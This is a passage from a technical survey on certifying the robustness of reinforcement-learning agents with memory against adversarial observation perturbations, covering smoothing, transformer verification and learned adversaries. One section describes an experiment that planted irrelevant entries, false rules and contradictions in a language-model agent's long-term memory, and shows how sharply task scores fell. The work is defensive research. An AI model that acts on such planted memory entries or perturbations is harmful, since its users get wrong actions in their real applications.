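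The numbers are worse for images. Changing every pixel of a Pong frame by 1/255 of its range gives a perturbation of length 84/255 = 0.33. Over 100 frames, the total length is 3.3. To certify even a 50% chance of a return that the agent reaches with probability 0.99, σ would have to be at least 1.4, which is more than the whole range of a pixel. A total budget of 1 over those 100 frames allows each pixel to change by only about 0.3/255. The guarantee is more useful against an attack on a few important frames, because the same budget allows every pixel in a single frame to change by 3/255.

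### Certified returns

The theorem applies to every return threshold, so it also gives a lower bound on the expected return. Suppose an agent always earns 0, 100 or 200, reaching at least 100 with probability 0.999 and 200 with probability 0.9. Its expected return is about 190. At B = σ, the certified probabilities are 0.98 and 0.61, so the expected return under attack is at least 100 × 0.98 + 100 × 0.61 = 159.

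The true probabilities are unknown, so Kumar and colleagues estimate them from 10,000 noisy episodes without an attack and report bounds with 95% confidence. The number of episodes limits the certificate. Even if all 10,000 succeed, a standard binomial bound gives only p ≥ 0.9997, so the certified probability falls below one half once B exceeds about 3.4σ.

They plot certified returns against B. To judge whether the guarantees are useful, they compare these returns with those that agents trained and run without smoothing achieve under an actual attack.

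| Task | Agent's input | Episode length | Certified return of the smoothed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, one round | 4 frames | About 100 steps | Higher than the ordinary agent's return under attack |
| Cart-Pole | 5 readings | Up to 200 steps | Higher than the ordinary agent's return under attack |
| Freeway | 4 frames | 250 steps | No such advantage claimed |
| Mountain Car | 5 readings | Up to 999 steps | No such advantage claimed |
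| Pong, full game | 4 frames | Until one side scores 21 goals | No useful guarantee |

In Cart-Pole, a smoothed agent with only one reading also had a useful certificate at large budgets. The ordinary agent was much more vulnerable with five readings than with one, possibly because its network had 20 inputs instead of four.

The smoothed agents withstood attacks much better than their certificates guaranteed. The bounds may be loose, but the attack may also have been weak. A smoothed agent is hard to attack because each action depends on a single noise vector that the adversary cannot predict.

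The formula cannot be improved without assumptions about the task. Kumar and colleagues show this by constructing a one-step game in which an attack lowers the success probability exactly to the bound. The full game of Pong is far from this worst case because each round depends only weakly on the one before, whereas the bound must allow for one perturbation affecting every later reward. An attack on all rounds needs a budget that grows with the square root of their number. To maintain the guarantee, σ would have to grow at the same rate, but the agent can tolerate no more noise than in a single round. A policy with a long memory may be closer to the worst case, since one perturbed observation can affect all its later decisions.

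### CROP

*CROP* offers three certificates, of which two require a memoryless policy. With CROP-LoAct, Wu and colleagues smooth the Q-values at each step. The agent averages its Q-values over many noisy copies of the current state and takes the action with the highest average. If q₁ and q₂ are the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the action cannot change under perturbations shorter than

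(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

For q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.5, this radius is 0.26σ. The method estimates the averages from samples, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

For a recurrent policy, this would be a per-step certificate with the memory held at its clean value. It is also unclear which memory the agent should carry forward, because each noisy copy produces a different hidden state. One solution would be to run many copies of the network, each with its own noise and hidden state, and average their Q-values. This would give a sequence certificate, whose radius bounds the ℓ2 norm of all perturbations up to the current step, taken together as one vector. At step 100, a radius of 0.26σ would cover a perturbation of 0.026σ at every step. The proof would also have to account for an adversary that learns about the copies' noise from earlier actions.

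CROP-LoRE uses similar radii to find every action that a perturbation of a given size could cause at each state. It searches the tree of resulting runs in a deterministic environment, and the lowest return in the tree is a lower bound on the episode's return. The method also requires a memoryless policy, because the search assumes that the current state determines the possible actions.

CROP-GRE smooths the return of the whole episode, much as Kumar and colleagues do. If perturbations have length at most ε at each of H steps, the p-th percentile of the return under attack is at least the p′-th percentile without one, where

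p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

If ε√H = σ, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the clean returns. Wu and colleagues prove this bound for a fixed sequence of perturbations and a policy that acts on the current state. But the theorem by Kumar and colleagues gives the same formula with B = ε√H, so the bound also holds for adaptive adversaries and recurrent policies.

CROP-GRE also bounds the mean return, but loosely. At ε√H = σ, it subtracts 80% of the range between the lowest and highest possible returns. The theorem by Kumar and colleagues implies a loss of at most 38% of that range, because no probability can fall by more than 0.38 at that budget.

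In experiments, Wu and colleagues certified much more in Freeway than in Pong. The Pong radii rose and fell periodically, so some moments in each rally were easier to certify than others. CROP-LoRE gave nonzero guarantees in Pong only for small perturbations and little noise. But for the most robust agents, its lower bounds often matched the returns under actual attacks.

### Training for larger guarantees

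Ordinary training with noise does not directly maximise the certified return. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) add a training objective that enlarges the certified radius at each step to raise the budget that the whole episode can withstand. This objective can disrupt Q-value learning, so they train a separate reference network in the usual way and make the smoothed policy imitate its actions. They report certified returns up to twice those of earlier training methods.

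An expected return can hide rare failures. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, instead certify

(1/β) ln E[exp(βG)],

where G is the return and a negative β gives more weight to bad outcomes. For example, an agent that earns 100 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest has a mean return of 90, but with β = −0.05 its risk-adjusted return is only 45. Their method also covers total budgets that use other measures of length. Training with some aversion to risk generally raised the certified bounds, especially for large budgets, but too much made the policies overly cautious and lowered them again.

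Both papers assume that the policy acts on the current state. For Euclidean budgets, extending the risk-adjusted certificate to recurrent policies needs no new theorem, because bounds on the probability that the return reaches each threshold also bound the quantity being certified. Experiments would have to show whether a recurrent policy can perform well enough with noise in its memory.

### Noise in use and safety

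The guarantee covers only the policy that runs with noise, so a designer cannot certify the noisy version and then switch the noise off to recover the lost performance. The test episodes must also come from the environment where the agent will work.

Kumar and colleagues certify returns, but their theorem applies to any event that either happens or doesn't in an episode, such as finishing without a collision. If the noisy agent avoids collisions in 99% of clean episodes, it avoids them in at least 91% under any attack with B = σ. The certificate still allows crashes in the other 9% and does not identify the steps at which they could happen. More noise or more test episodes can raise the bound, but never to 100%.

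## Attention and long contexts as memory

A recurrent policy merges each new observation into one vector, whereas a transformer policy keeps a separate entry for each past observation and recombines the entries at every step. An error in the recurrent vector passes through the update once per step, so its size after 50 steps depends on 50 successive factors. An error in a transformer's entry stays the same, and only the attention weight on that entry changes between steps, so a false entry can have no effect for 80 steps and its full effect at step 81.

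### When a perturbed observation leaves the context

Suppose a policy recomputes everything from the last K observations at each step. A perturbed observation then directly affects K decisions before it leaves the window. With K = 50, the last of these decisions comes 49 steps after the perturbation, however many layers the network has.

To save time, many transformers store the keys and values they computed for earlier entries, which lets a perturbed observation affect decisions for longer. At each layer, the entry for step t uses entries from up to K − 1 steps earlier, and the layer below has already added information to those from up to K − 1 steps before that. With L layers, an observation can affect decisions up to L(K − 1) steps later, which is 294 steps for K = 50 and six layers. Deleting the perturbed entry from the store wouldn't remove its influence, because later entries already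 contain some of its information. If the context is unlimited, the perturbed entry stays in the store indefinitely.

Policies that record their own actions in the context can carry an error even longer. For example, a heater controller might switch on below 18 degrees, switch off above 22, and otherwise repeat its last action, with a context that holds one reading and one action. If the room is at 20 degrees with the heater on, a single false reading of 23 switches the heater off. The false reading leaves the context at the next step, but the controller keeps repeating the recorded "off" action until the room cools to below 18 degrees.

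For discrete actions, a sequence certificate prevents perturbed observations from affecting the policy through recorded actions, because those actions stay correct. For a window with stored keys and values, the certificate must allow L(K − 1) + 1 observations to vary together, instead of K.

### How attention weights scale the effect

The current entry supplies a query vector q, and every stored entry i supplies a key k_i and a value v_i. The score s_i is the dot product q · k_i, usually divided by the square root of the vectors' length, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

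α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

If a perturbation changes only the value v_i, the output Σ α_i v_i changes by that amount times the attention weight α_i. Uniform attention over n entries therefore passes on only 1/n of the change to a single entry, while sharp attention can pass on 99% of it.

The dilution is weaker protection than it seems, because a perturbation can also raise the score of the entry it changes. Among 100 entries with equal scores, each has a weight of 1%, but an entry whose score rises by 4.6 gets half of the total weight. With 10,000 entries, the score must rise by 9.2 to get half, since the required rise grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries.

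Uniform attention also gives little protection when the adversary perturbs every entry. In the cue task from the discussion of contracting networks, an agent receives a cue of +1 or −1, then k readings of zero, and must report the cue's sign. A uniform average is the running total divided by k + 1, so it fails at the same perturbation size as the running total, when each reading is off by 1/(k + 1).

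Sharper attention does much better here. Let the score of a reading x be β|x|, so that large readings attract more weight. The worst attack on a positive cue lowers it to 1 − ε and turns every zero into −ε. The output keeps the right sign as long as

(1 − ε) exp(β(1 − ε)) > k ε exp(βε).

| Delay k | Limit on ε, uniform attention (β = 0) | With β = 10 | With β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
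| 50 | 0.020 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

As β grows, the limit approaches 0.5, the tolerance of the idealised rounding memory. Attention also does better than that memory when one reading is off by more than 0.5. If a corridor reading becomes −0.6 after a cue of 1, the rounding memory computes 0.4 and erases the cue. With β = 50, attention still gives almost all its weight to the cue, because both entries are in the context and the cue is larger. A false entry larger than the real cue would get more weight than the cue while it stayed in the context.

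### Why dot-product attention has no global bound

The contraction bounds for recurrent networks rely on a constant that limits how much one update can stretch a difference. Dot-product attention has no such constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, as *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proved. The cause is visible with three entries that are plain numbers, 0, M and −M. Let the score between two entries be their product and the value be the entry itself. The entry 0 gives every score as 0, so its attention is uniform and its output is 0. If it changes to a small x, the scores become about 0, Mx and −Mx, and both the scores and the values grow with M. The slope of the output at x = 0 is

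1/3 + (variance of the entries) = 1/3 + 2M²/3.

The slope is 67 for M = 10 and about 6,667 for M = 100. In the second case, raising the middle entry by 0.001 moves its output from 0 to 6.7.

Attention's unbounded sensitivity comes from the product of query and key, which turns a small change in input into a large change in score. The softmax itself has bounded sensitivity. Ataei (2026) proves in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that the absolute changes in all the weights sum to at most half the range of the score changes, whatever the number of entries. If every score moves by at most 0.1 in either direction, at most 5% of the total weight can shift between entries.

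*On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) shows that dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded. In practice, pixel limits and normalisation layers bound them. But according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the bound on the constant grows with both the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence, so it is weakest for long contexts. Replacing the dot product with a score based on the distance between two entries gives a finite constant even for unbounded inputs.

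Attention scores in trained networks can be quite sensitive to small changes in the input. Ataei computed guaranteed ranges for the attention weights in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. When the vector for every token (a word or part of a word) could move by 1% of its length, the typical head had at least one weight whose upper bound was about 14 times its lower bound.

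### Verifying a transformer

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) introduced the first verifier for these networks. It uses linear bounds, like the verifiers for LSTMs, and faces a similar difficulty with products of two perturbed quantities. POPQORN's search for each pair of planes by gradient descent would be too slow, since a transformer computes such products for every pair of entries. The 2020 method uses a formula instead. If q lies between q_L and q_U and k lies between k_L and k_U, then (q − q_L)(k − k_L) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives a lower plane:

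qk ≥ k_L q + q_L k − q_L k_L.

The upper corner gives another valid lower plane, k_U q + q_U k − q_U k_U. For q and k between 0 and 2, the lower corner gives the plane 0 and the upper corner gives 2q + 2k − 4. The first is exact when either factor is 0, and the second when either factor is 2. The 2020 verifier always uses the plane from the lower corner.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, take a weighted average of the planes and use gradient descent to adjust the weights to improve the final result, much as PROVER does for LSTMs. They tested ten classifiers of film and business reviews with one to six layers, perturbing the numerical representation of one word at a time. The averaging made little difference with one layer, but with six it certified perturbations up to 3.6 times as large as the 2020 method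 could. With six layers, an average search for the largest certifiable perturbation on the film reviews took 16 minutes instead of 11 seconds.

Other work has improved the bounds on the softmax. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) bounds the function as a whole instead of bounding its exponentials and divisions one at a time, and certifies more image classifications than the earlier linear bounds. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) looks for the exact size of the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction. Exact methods of this kind use a piecewise-linear substitute for the softmax and don't scale as well as bounding methods.

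The networks in current benchmarks are still small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes two vision transformers included in the annual competition for verifiers. The transformers have two and three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, and classify about 60% of clean images correctly. One divides each image into four patches and the other into sixteen, so attention operates over only a few entries. Verifiers get 100 seconds to prove that changing each pixel by 1/255 does not change the label. Fewer than half of the participating teams voted to include these networks in the main track.

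### Clean and perturbed queries

Ataei's study of single attention heads separates two cases that matter for memory. In the first, the adversary has altered stored entries but not the current entry, which supplies the query. In the second, the adversary can alter both.

With a clean query, the exact worst case is easy to compute. Let h_i be the part of value v_i that counts towards some quantity of interest, such as the score of an action. The head's output exceeds a threshold c exactly when

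Σ_i exp(s_i) (h_i − c) > 0.

Each term depends on one stored entry, so the verifier can find the worst perturbation of each entry separately, add up the results and adjust c until the sum is zero. The condition in the cue task is this test with c = 0. In tests with small vectors, the calculation took 0.11 seconds for ten entries and 115 seconds for 10,000.

Once the query can vary too, all the scores depend on it and the problem no longer splits into parts. Ataei proves that the problem is NP-hard even with two entries, if each can vary in a box. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error within 0.5% of the output's range when scores can move by one or two units. A sequence certificate must cover this harder case, because the adversary can perturb the current observation as well as the old ones. Combining a proof that assumes a clean query with a per-step certificate,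 which assumes a clean memory, still misses attacks that perturb both.

Ataei's own certificate for a varying query treats scores and values jointly, so it keeps the link between the positions a head attends to and the values at those positions. The table compares it with CROWN, a standard verifier based on linear bounds, on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with a five-token context. Each figure is the median overestimate of the worst case, as a share of the output's true range.

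| Query | Perturbation of each varying token, relative to its length | CROWN | Ataei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Clean | 1% | 11% | 2.2% |
| Perturbed | 0.2% | 19% | 1.9% |
| Perturbed | 1% | 217% | 9.8% |

The extra precision takes much longer to compute. CROWN needed about 0.02 seconds per head, whereas the joint certificate for a varying query took 22 seconds with five tokens, 115 with nine and 382 with thirteen. A simpler bound handles a million entries in 1.4 seconds once the ranges of scores and values are known, but its error doesn't become small relative to the output's range even for tiny perturbations.

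Ataei also explains that CROWN loses so much precision because it bounds each operation separately. The worst perturbation for one operation is usually not the worst for another, so the sum of the separate worst cases is more than any single perturbation can achieve. Ataei predicts that this effect alone typically makes bounds on the curved part of a GPT-2 layer's response (what remains after subtracting its linear approximation) 140 times too large. At the smallest perturbations, where the prediction is most reliable, CROWN's actual bounds were even looser than predicted. Choosing better planes for each operation does not remove this looseness, because the verifier still bounds the operations separately.

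### A certificate over a long context

For a policy, the verifier would have to let every observation the policy can attend to vary jointly, including the current one, and repeat the proof for each action in the episode. In the usual design, each entry attends only to earlier ones, so its key and value don't change once the network has computed them. The verifier can therefore reuse its bounds on old entries and compute new bounds only for the latest entry.

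The number of products is a bigger obstacle. A head that compares vectors of 64 numbers computes 81,600 perturbed products for a context of 50 entries, and 32 million for 1,000 entries. The seven-step LSTM that POPQORN certified had 672 such products. Ataei's method for a clean query avoids this growth, but it requires stored entries to vary independently. They do in the first layer, but in deeper layers one perturbed observation has already affected all later entries.

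Randomized smoothing scales much better because Kumar and colleagues' theorem covers any dependence on the history. As with stacked frames, the agent needs to add noise to each observation only once, before the observation enters the context.

### Rewards and returns in the context

Some transformer policies read rewards as well as observations, which gives an adversary another input to alter. A decision transformer predicts actions from a sequence of observations, past actions and the return it still has to earn. The user sets a target return at the start, and the agent subtracts each reward as it arrives:

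G_{t+1} = G_t − r_t.

The remaining target G is a running total that keeps the effect of every past reward. If one reward is recorded 5 points too high, G is 5 points too low at every later step, even after that reward has dropped out of the window. A certificate that covers only the last K entries would not account for this error unless it also allowed G to vary by the accumulated amount. Perturbing only the observations doesn't cause this error, as long as the actions and the true rewards stay the same.

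In-context reinforcement learning relies on the context even more heavily. The agent's weights stay fixed, and it adapts to a new task by reading the results of its earlier attempts. Suppose such an agent chooses between two levers that give 1 point with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. It pulls each lever 50 times, typically earning about 30 and 25 points, and compares the average rewards. Changing six of the first lever's wins to losses lowers its average to 0.48, so the agent switches to the worse lever. A longer context doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent no longer collects new results from the first lever to dilute the false ones. A short window would eventually drop the false results, but also everything else the agent knew about that lever.

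### State-space models and linear attention

State-space models replace the growing context with a fixed-size state, so a perturbation persists as it would in a linear recurrence, scaled at each step by the fraction of the state that the model retains. In selective versions, the input also determines how much of the old state to keep, so a perturbation can cause the model to write new content to the state or erase old content, as it can through the gate of a GRU.

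Linear attention shows that a fixed size doesn't imply forgetting. Its simplest form stores a matrix S and updates it by

S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_tᵀ,

then reads out S_t q_t. An error in one entry stays in the sum at full size for the rest of the episode, while a window would have dropped it. Versions that multiply S by a factor below 1 at each step do forget. Wang, He and colleagues found that noise in one frame could change the later choices of a policy with a linear transformer, as it did for their recurrent agents.

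### Agents that rewrite a text memory

Agents based on language models often summarise their past in words, because the full record would be too long or too expensive to process. At each step, the model reads its previous summary p_{t-1}, its last action and the new observation, and writes a new summary:

p_t = f(p_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).

When a model repeatedly rewrites a summary of its history, the summary is a recurrent hidden state made of text. If it records a task as done when it isn't, the model may copy the claim into every later summary. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-consistency bias. In one run that Choi and colleagues followed, the summary claimed that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The observations repeatedly described the pot as empty, but the claim survived several updates, then became vague and disappeared without the model ever correcting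 it. The model did correct a false claim about the agent's location, but that claim later came back. Choi and colleagues chose this run after the fact, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often.

They compared four additions to ordinary imitation training. One of them, Update Stability, is modelled on contraction. It edits the old summary by deleting a sentence, swapping an object or place, or inserting a statement, and measures how much the edit changes the model's internal representation of the new summary. Training penalises the ratio

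ρ = (change in the new representation) / (change in the old summary's embedding)

whenever it exceeds 1, where an embedding is a vector that represents the meaning of a text.

This falls well short of a contraction guarantee, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. The penalty is zero at ρ = 1, where an error keeps its full size, whereas contraction needs a limit below 1. The ratio also measures the old and new summaries in different ways, so multiplying ratios from successive steps doesn't track an error over time. The model also receives the correct new summary while the representation is computed, so a low ratio doesn't show that the model would write the correct summary by itself.

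Another addition, Reward Preservation, trains the representation to predict a label for progress in the task. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter model on tasks not seen in training, before and after further reinforcement learning on recorded runs. ScienceWorld contains simple science experiments described in text, and ALFWorld contains household tasks.

| Training | ScienceWorld score, before | After | ALFWorld success, before | After |
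|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 45.2 | 42.1 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| With Update Stability | 48.6 | 49.0 | 94.8% | 94.0% |
| With Reward Preservation | 49.0 | 50.5 | 95.5% | 94.8% |
| With all four additions | 47.7 | 49.7 | 91.8% | 93.3% |

Update Stability helped, but Reward Preservation did slightly better without limiting sensitivity. The differences on ALFWorld are small. Before the reinforcement learning, Update Stability's gain there was three of 134 episodes, and with a second language model the gain disappeared on unseen tasks. None of these runs included an attack, and Choi and colleagues did not measure whether either method made false claims disappear sooner.

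### Errors planted in an agent's memory

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE-Claw*, tested the effect of a corrupted memory more directly. Their benchmark gives an agent access to real applications such as email and a calendar, and checks the final state of those applications. For four tasks, they moved important requirements from the instructions into the agent's long-term memory. They then added irrelevant entries, plausible but false rules, or contradictory versions of the same facts. The scores, out of 100, are for the language model Qwen3.5-Plus:

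| Task | Intact memory | Irrelevant entries | False rules | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference tracker | 77 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Benchmark administrator | 85 | 56 | 35 | 49 |
| Competitor radar | 62 | 57 | 55 | 55 |
| Email triage | 45 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| Average | 67.3 | 44.0 | 33.8 | 37.3 |

Irrelevant entries alone lowered performance by 23 points on average, although the correct facts were still in the memory. Diluted attention could be the reason, but the study didn't examine the model's attention. More than half of that drop comes from the conference tracker, and Liang and colleagues present the results as a diagnostic for four tasks, not as a general estimate. The edits went straight into the memory, so a guarantee against perturbed observations, including one from randomized smoothing, would not cover such an attack.

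### Why norm bounds do not carry over to text

A certificate for sensor readings covers every change up to some size ε, but text has no comparable small change. Adding the single word "not" can reverse an instruction, while a complete paraphrase can preserve its meaning. Insertions also shift every later word, which a certificate for fixed positions doesn't cover. The region that Liu and colleagues certify around a word may contain no other word, as with the film-review certificates for LSTMs.

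A list of permitted replacements describes word changes better. With five candidates at each of 20 positions, there are about 95 trillion versions of a text. Ataei shows that for one attention head, finding the exact worst case over all of them requires only about 500 scores. This is because each stored word contributes its own term once the query is fixed, and the verifier can try the five possible queries in turn. The method doesn't extend to a whole network, where later layers mix the words, and it can't cover an attacker who may write anything, for instance on a web page the agent reads.

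Text memory could help a verifier because it can remove an error completely, as a memory that rounds does. This happens if the model always picks the most likely next token and the perturbation doesn't change any token of the new summary. A proof could treat the tokens of each summary like discrete actions and certify them one after another. But the agents in *KEEPER* write summaries of up to 150 tokens. Even if each token independently had a 99% chance of being certified, the chance of certifying a 150-token summary would be only 22%, and the agent writes a new summary at every step.

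## Whether memory helps or harms under adversarial observations

In principle, memory cannot lower the return an agent can guarantee against an adversary, because a history-dependent policy can ignore its past and act as a memoryless one. A memoryless policy keeps its guarantee even if the adversary has memory. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that an adversary facing a fixed memoryless policy solves an ordinary Markov decision process, so its best perturbation depends only on the current state. The open questions are how much memory can raise the guarantee and whether training finds policies that benefit from memory.

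### An example with no best policy

The same 2020 work contains two negative results about memoryless policies. Both assume an adversary that always replaces a given state with the same substitute. The first is that, in some environments, no deterministic memoryless policy does at least as well as a certain random one from every starting state. The second is that some environments have no memoryless policy, deterministic or random, that is best from every starting state.

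One example proves both. An agent in state 1, 2 or 3 can stay or move to the next state, and state 3 leads back to state 1. The agent earns 1 for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3. The adversary can show the agent any of the three states. With γ = 0.99, the best possible return without an attack is 100. (The paper's printed transitions for states 2 and 3 contradict its values, so the transitions here are chosen to match the values.) The table gives each policy's guaranteed return. The last two policies need memory and are additions to the original example.

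| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, otherwise stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Move once, then always stay | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Stay, but move after any step without a reward | 99 | 100 | 100 |

A memoryless policy must always stay to guarantee 100 from states 2 and 3. But always staying earns nothing from state 1, where flipping a coin guarantees 50, so no memoryless policy is best from every state.

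Zhang and colleagues leave history-dependent policies and other definitions of an optimal policy to further work. In their example, memory does not produce a policy that is best from every state. To earn 100, the agent's first action must be to move if it starts in state 1 and to stay if it starts in state 2, but the adversary can make the first observation identical in both cases. Memory still raises the guarantees a lot. If every episode starts in state 1, moving once and then staying earns 100, while no memoryless policy can guarantee more than about 61. The gain comes from remembering past actions, or rewards in the last row, which the adversary cannot falsify here, though the observations themselves may be worthless.

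A known distribution of starting states also removes the conflict between states, because each policy then has a single expected return. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a proof that a policy optimising this return can be found in that case.

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, consider perturbations that never turn a state into one with a different optimal action. Under this condition, the best policy without an attack is also the best policy under attack. That policy is memoryless, so in theory memory adds nothing. Li and colleagues believe most practical tasks meet this condition. The three-state example does not, because the adversary can swap a state where the agent should move with one where it should stay.

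### A fixed adversary

The main argument for memory starts from a fixed adversary. If the adversary shows the agent ŝ in state s with probability ν(ŝ | s), the agent faces an ordinary partially observable problem with these observation probabilities. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves this and concludes that an agent may need its history to respond well.

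One example is a small grid with a target worth +1 and traps worth −1, where the adversary can show the agent a cell next to its true one. The best policy for clean observations has no neural network and no approximation error, but under the worst adversary it repeatedly runs into a trap. A planning program computed a controller with eight memory states for the same adversary, and this controller reached the target almost as reliably as without an attack.

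However, the controller was designed for one known pattern of false observations, and the adversary was not adapted afterward. A new adversary could look for patterns that mislead the controller. The example shows that history can reveal the true state when the agent knows how the adversary behaves, but it gives no guarantee against an adversary that responds to the agent's memory.

A policy can also become more robust without memory. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo et al., 2025) describes an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The wide bridge is safer in fog, and a memoryless policy can learn to take it without knowing its position any better.

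### LSTM agents trained against learned adversaries

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in 2021 on four simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and HalfCheetah) that earn rewards for moving forward. Without an attack, the agent observes the full state, which has between 11 and 111 entries, depending on the robot. The adversary could change each entry by up to 0.05 on Walker2d, 0.075 on Hopper and 0.15 on the other two.

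Their method alternates between training the agent and training the adversary, each against the current version of the other. The adversary is a neural network that chooses perturbations and receives the negative of the agent's reward. The memoryless agents had two layers of 64 units, while the recurrent ones had an LSTM with 64 units.

Zhang and colleagues attacked each trained agent in six ways, including with 100 to 200 newly trained adversaries. Each cell below gives the average return without an attack, then the lowest average return under the six attacks. The smoothness penalty discourages changes in the action when the observation changes slightly.

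| Training | Policy | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Memoryless | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Ordinary | LSTM | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| Learned adversary | Memoryless | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| Learned adversary | LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
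| Smoothness penalty | Memoryless | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| Adversary and penalty | LSTM | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

With ordinary training, the LSTM was not robust and did slightly worse than the memoryless policy on HalfCheetah. When trained with a learned adversary, it did better on all four tasks. An LSTM's memory therefore seems to help against an adversary only if the LSTM was trained with one.

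The last row has the best results, but the table includes no memoryless agent trained with both the adversary and the penalty, so we can't tell how much of that row's success is due to memory. On Ant, a memoryless policy trained with the penalty alone scored 2,511 under attack, while an LSTM trained with the adversary alone scored 716. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between errors a network makes because its input has changed slightly and weaknesses a policy would have even with perfect features. The penalty mainly addresses these errors, while memory mainly addresses the weaknesses. The errors may be the larger problem when the input has 111 entries, as it does on Ant.

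Each figure comes from a single agent, the one with median robustness among 21 training runs. This is better than reporting the best run, but it doesn't show how much the two architectures' results overlap. Some differences are small relative to the variation across episodes. On HalfCheetah, the LSTM's advantage was 315 points, while the standard deviations across episodes were 2,097 for the memoryless policy and 1,488 for the LSTM. Robustness also fluctuated during training. On Hopper, the agent in the last row earned 3,181 under one attack when training was 80% complete, but 2,244 at the end.

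### The penalty for memory without an attack

The case against memory is partly about training. Wang and colleagues, whose paired games show or hide part of the state, define two measures to separate the effects of memory. Memory bias is the return of an agent with memory on the fully observable version minus the return of a memoryless agent on that version. The observability gap is how much return the agent with memory loses when the game hides part of the state. Together they give

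return on the hidden version = memoryless return on the full version + memory bias − observability gap.

All seven architectures had a negative memory bias on average over the games, even though each network could bypass its memory.

Similar returns can have different causes. On the hidden versions, the gated delta network scored 0.469 and the MinGRU 0.471, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gated delta network's observability gap was smaller by 0.090, so it recovered more of what the game hid. Its memory bias was lower by 0.091, which cancelled this advantage.

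In further tests on Battleship and Minesweeper, a larger hidden state tended to reduce the observability gap, but adding memory layers beyond a certain point worsened the bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that deeper memories are harder to optimise. They suggest the bias may also worsen because influence spreads over irrelevant old frames, but say this is difficult to prove. They matched the networks by hidden-state size rather than by number of weights or training time, so the ranking of architectures could change under a different basis for comparison.

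None of these runs included an adversary. The evidence for greater sensitivity comes from the single-frame noise described earlier and from a test in which Wang and colleagues shuffled the first few observations of recorded runs. The shuffling changed later preferences in the games they show, so at least some of the sensitivity comes from the memory rather than the image encoder.

The same penalty appears in the 2021 robot experiments. Without an attack, the LSTM with ordinary training earned 1,687 less reward than the memoryless policy on Walker2d and 1,508 less on HalfCheetah, with little difference on the other two tasks. After training with an adversary, which made the task partially observable, the LSTM earned between 349 and 928 more than the memoryless policy on clean observations. This may be because an LSTM can infer from earlier readings that no attack is under way, while a memoryless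 agent has to act cautiously all the time. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Their smoothness penalty also shows that certification can require a lot of computation. For memoryless policies, they computed the penalty from guaranteed bounds on the network. They considered such bounds too computationally demanding for an LSTM, so they used a short gradient search for bad perturbations, which gives no guarantee.

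### Random errors and consistent errors

Whether memory corrects errors or makes them worse also depends on how the errors at different steps are related. In the earlier sensor example, readings average 0.5 in state A and −0.5 in state B, with noise of standard deviation 1. Here the state is A throughout the episode, and the agent guesses the state from the sign of either its last reading or the sum of many readings. The table gives the probability that it guesses correctly.

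| Error added to each reading | Last reading only | Sum of 20 readings | Sum of 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 98.7% | almost 100% |
| 0.6 up or down at random | 66% | 97% | almost 100% |
| Always 0.2 down | 62% | 91% | 99.9% |
| Always 0.6 down | 46% | 33% | 16% |

Independent errors largely cancel across readings, so memory removes almost all the damage from the random error of 0.6. A consistent error of the same size exceeds the signal of 0.5, so more readings only increase the agent's confidence in the wrong state. If the consistent error is smaller than the signal, memory still helps, but the agent needs more readings.

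An adversary with a limit on each step can always push the observations in the same direction. Tests that add fresh random noise at every step favour policies with memory, because memory can average out that noise. These tests are therefore poor evidence about deliberate attacks.

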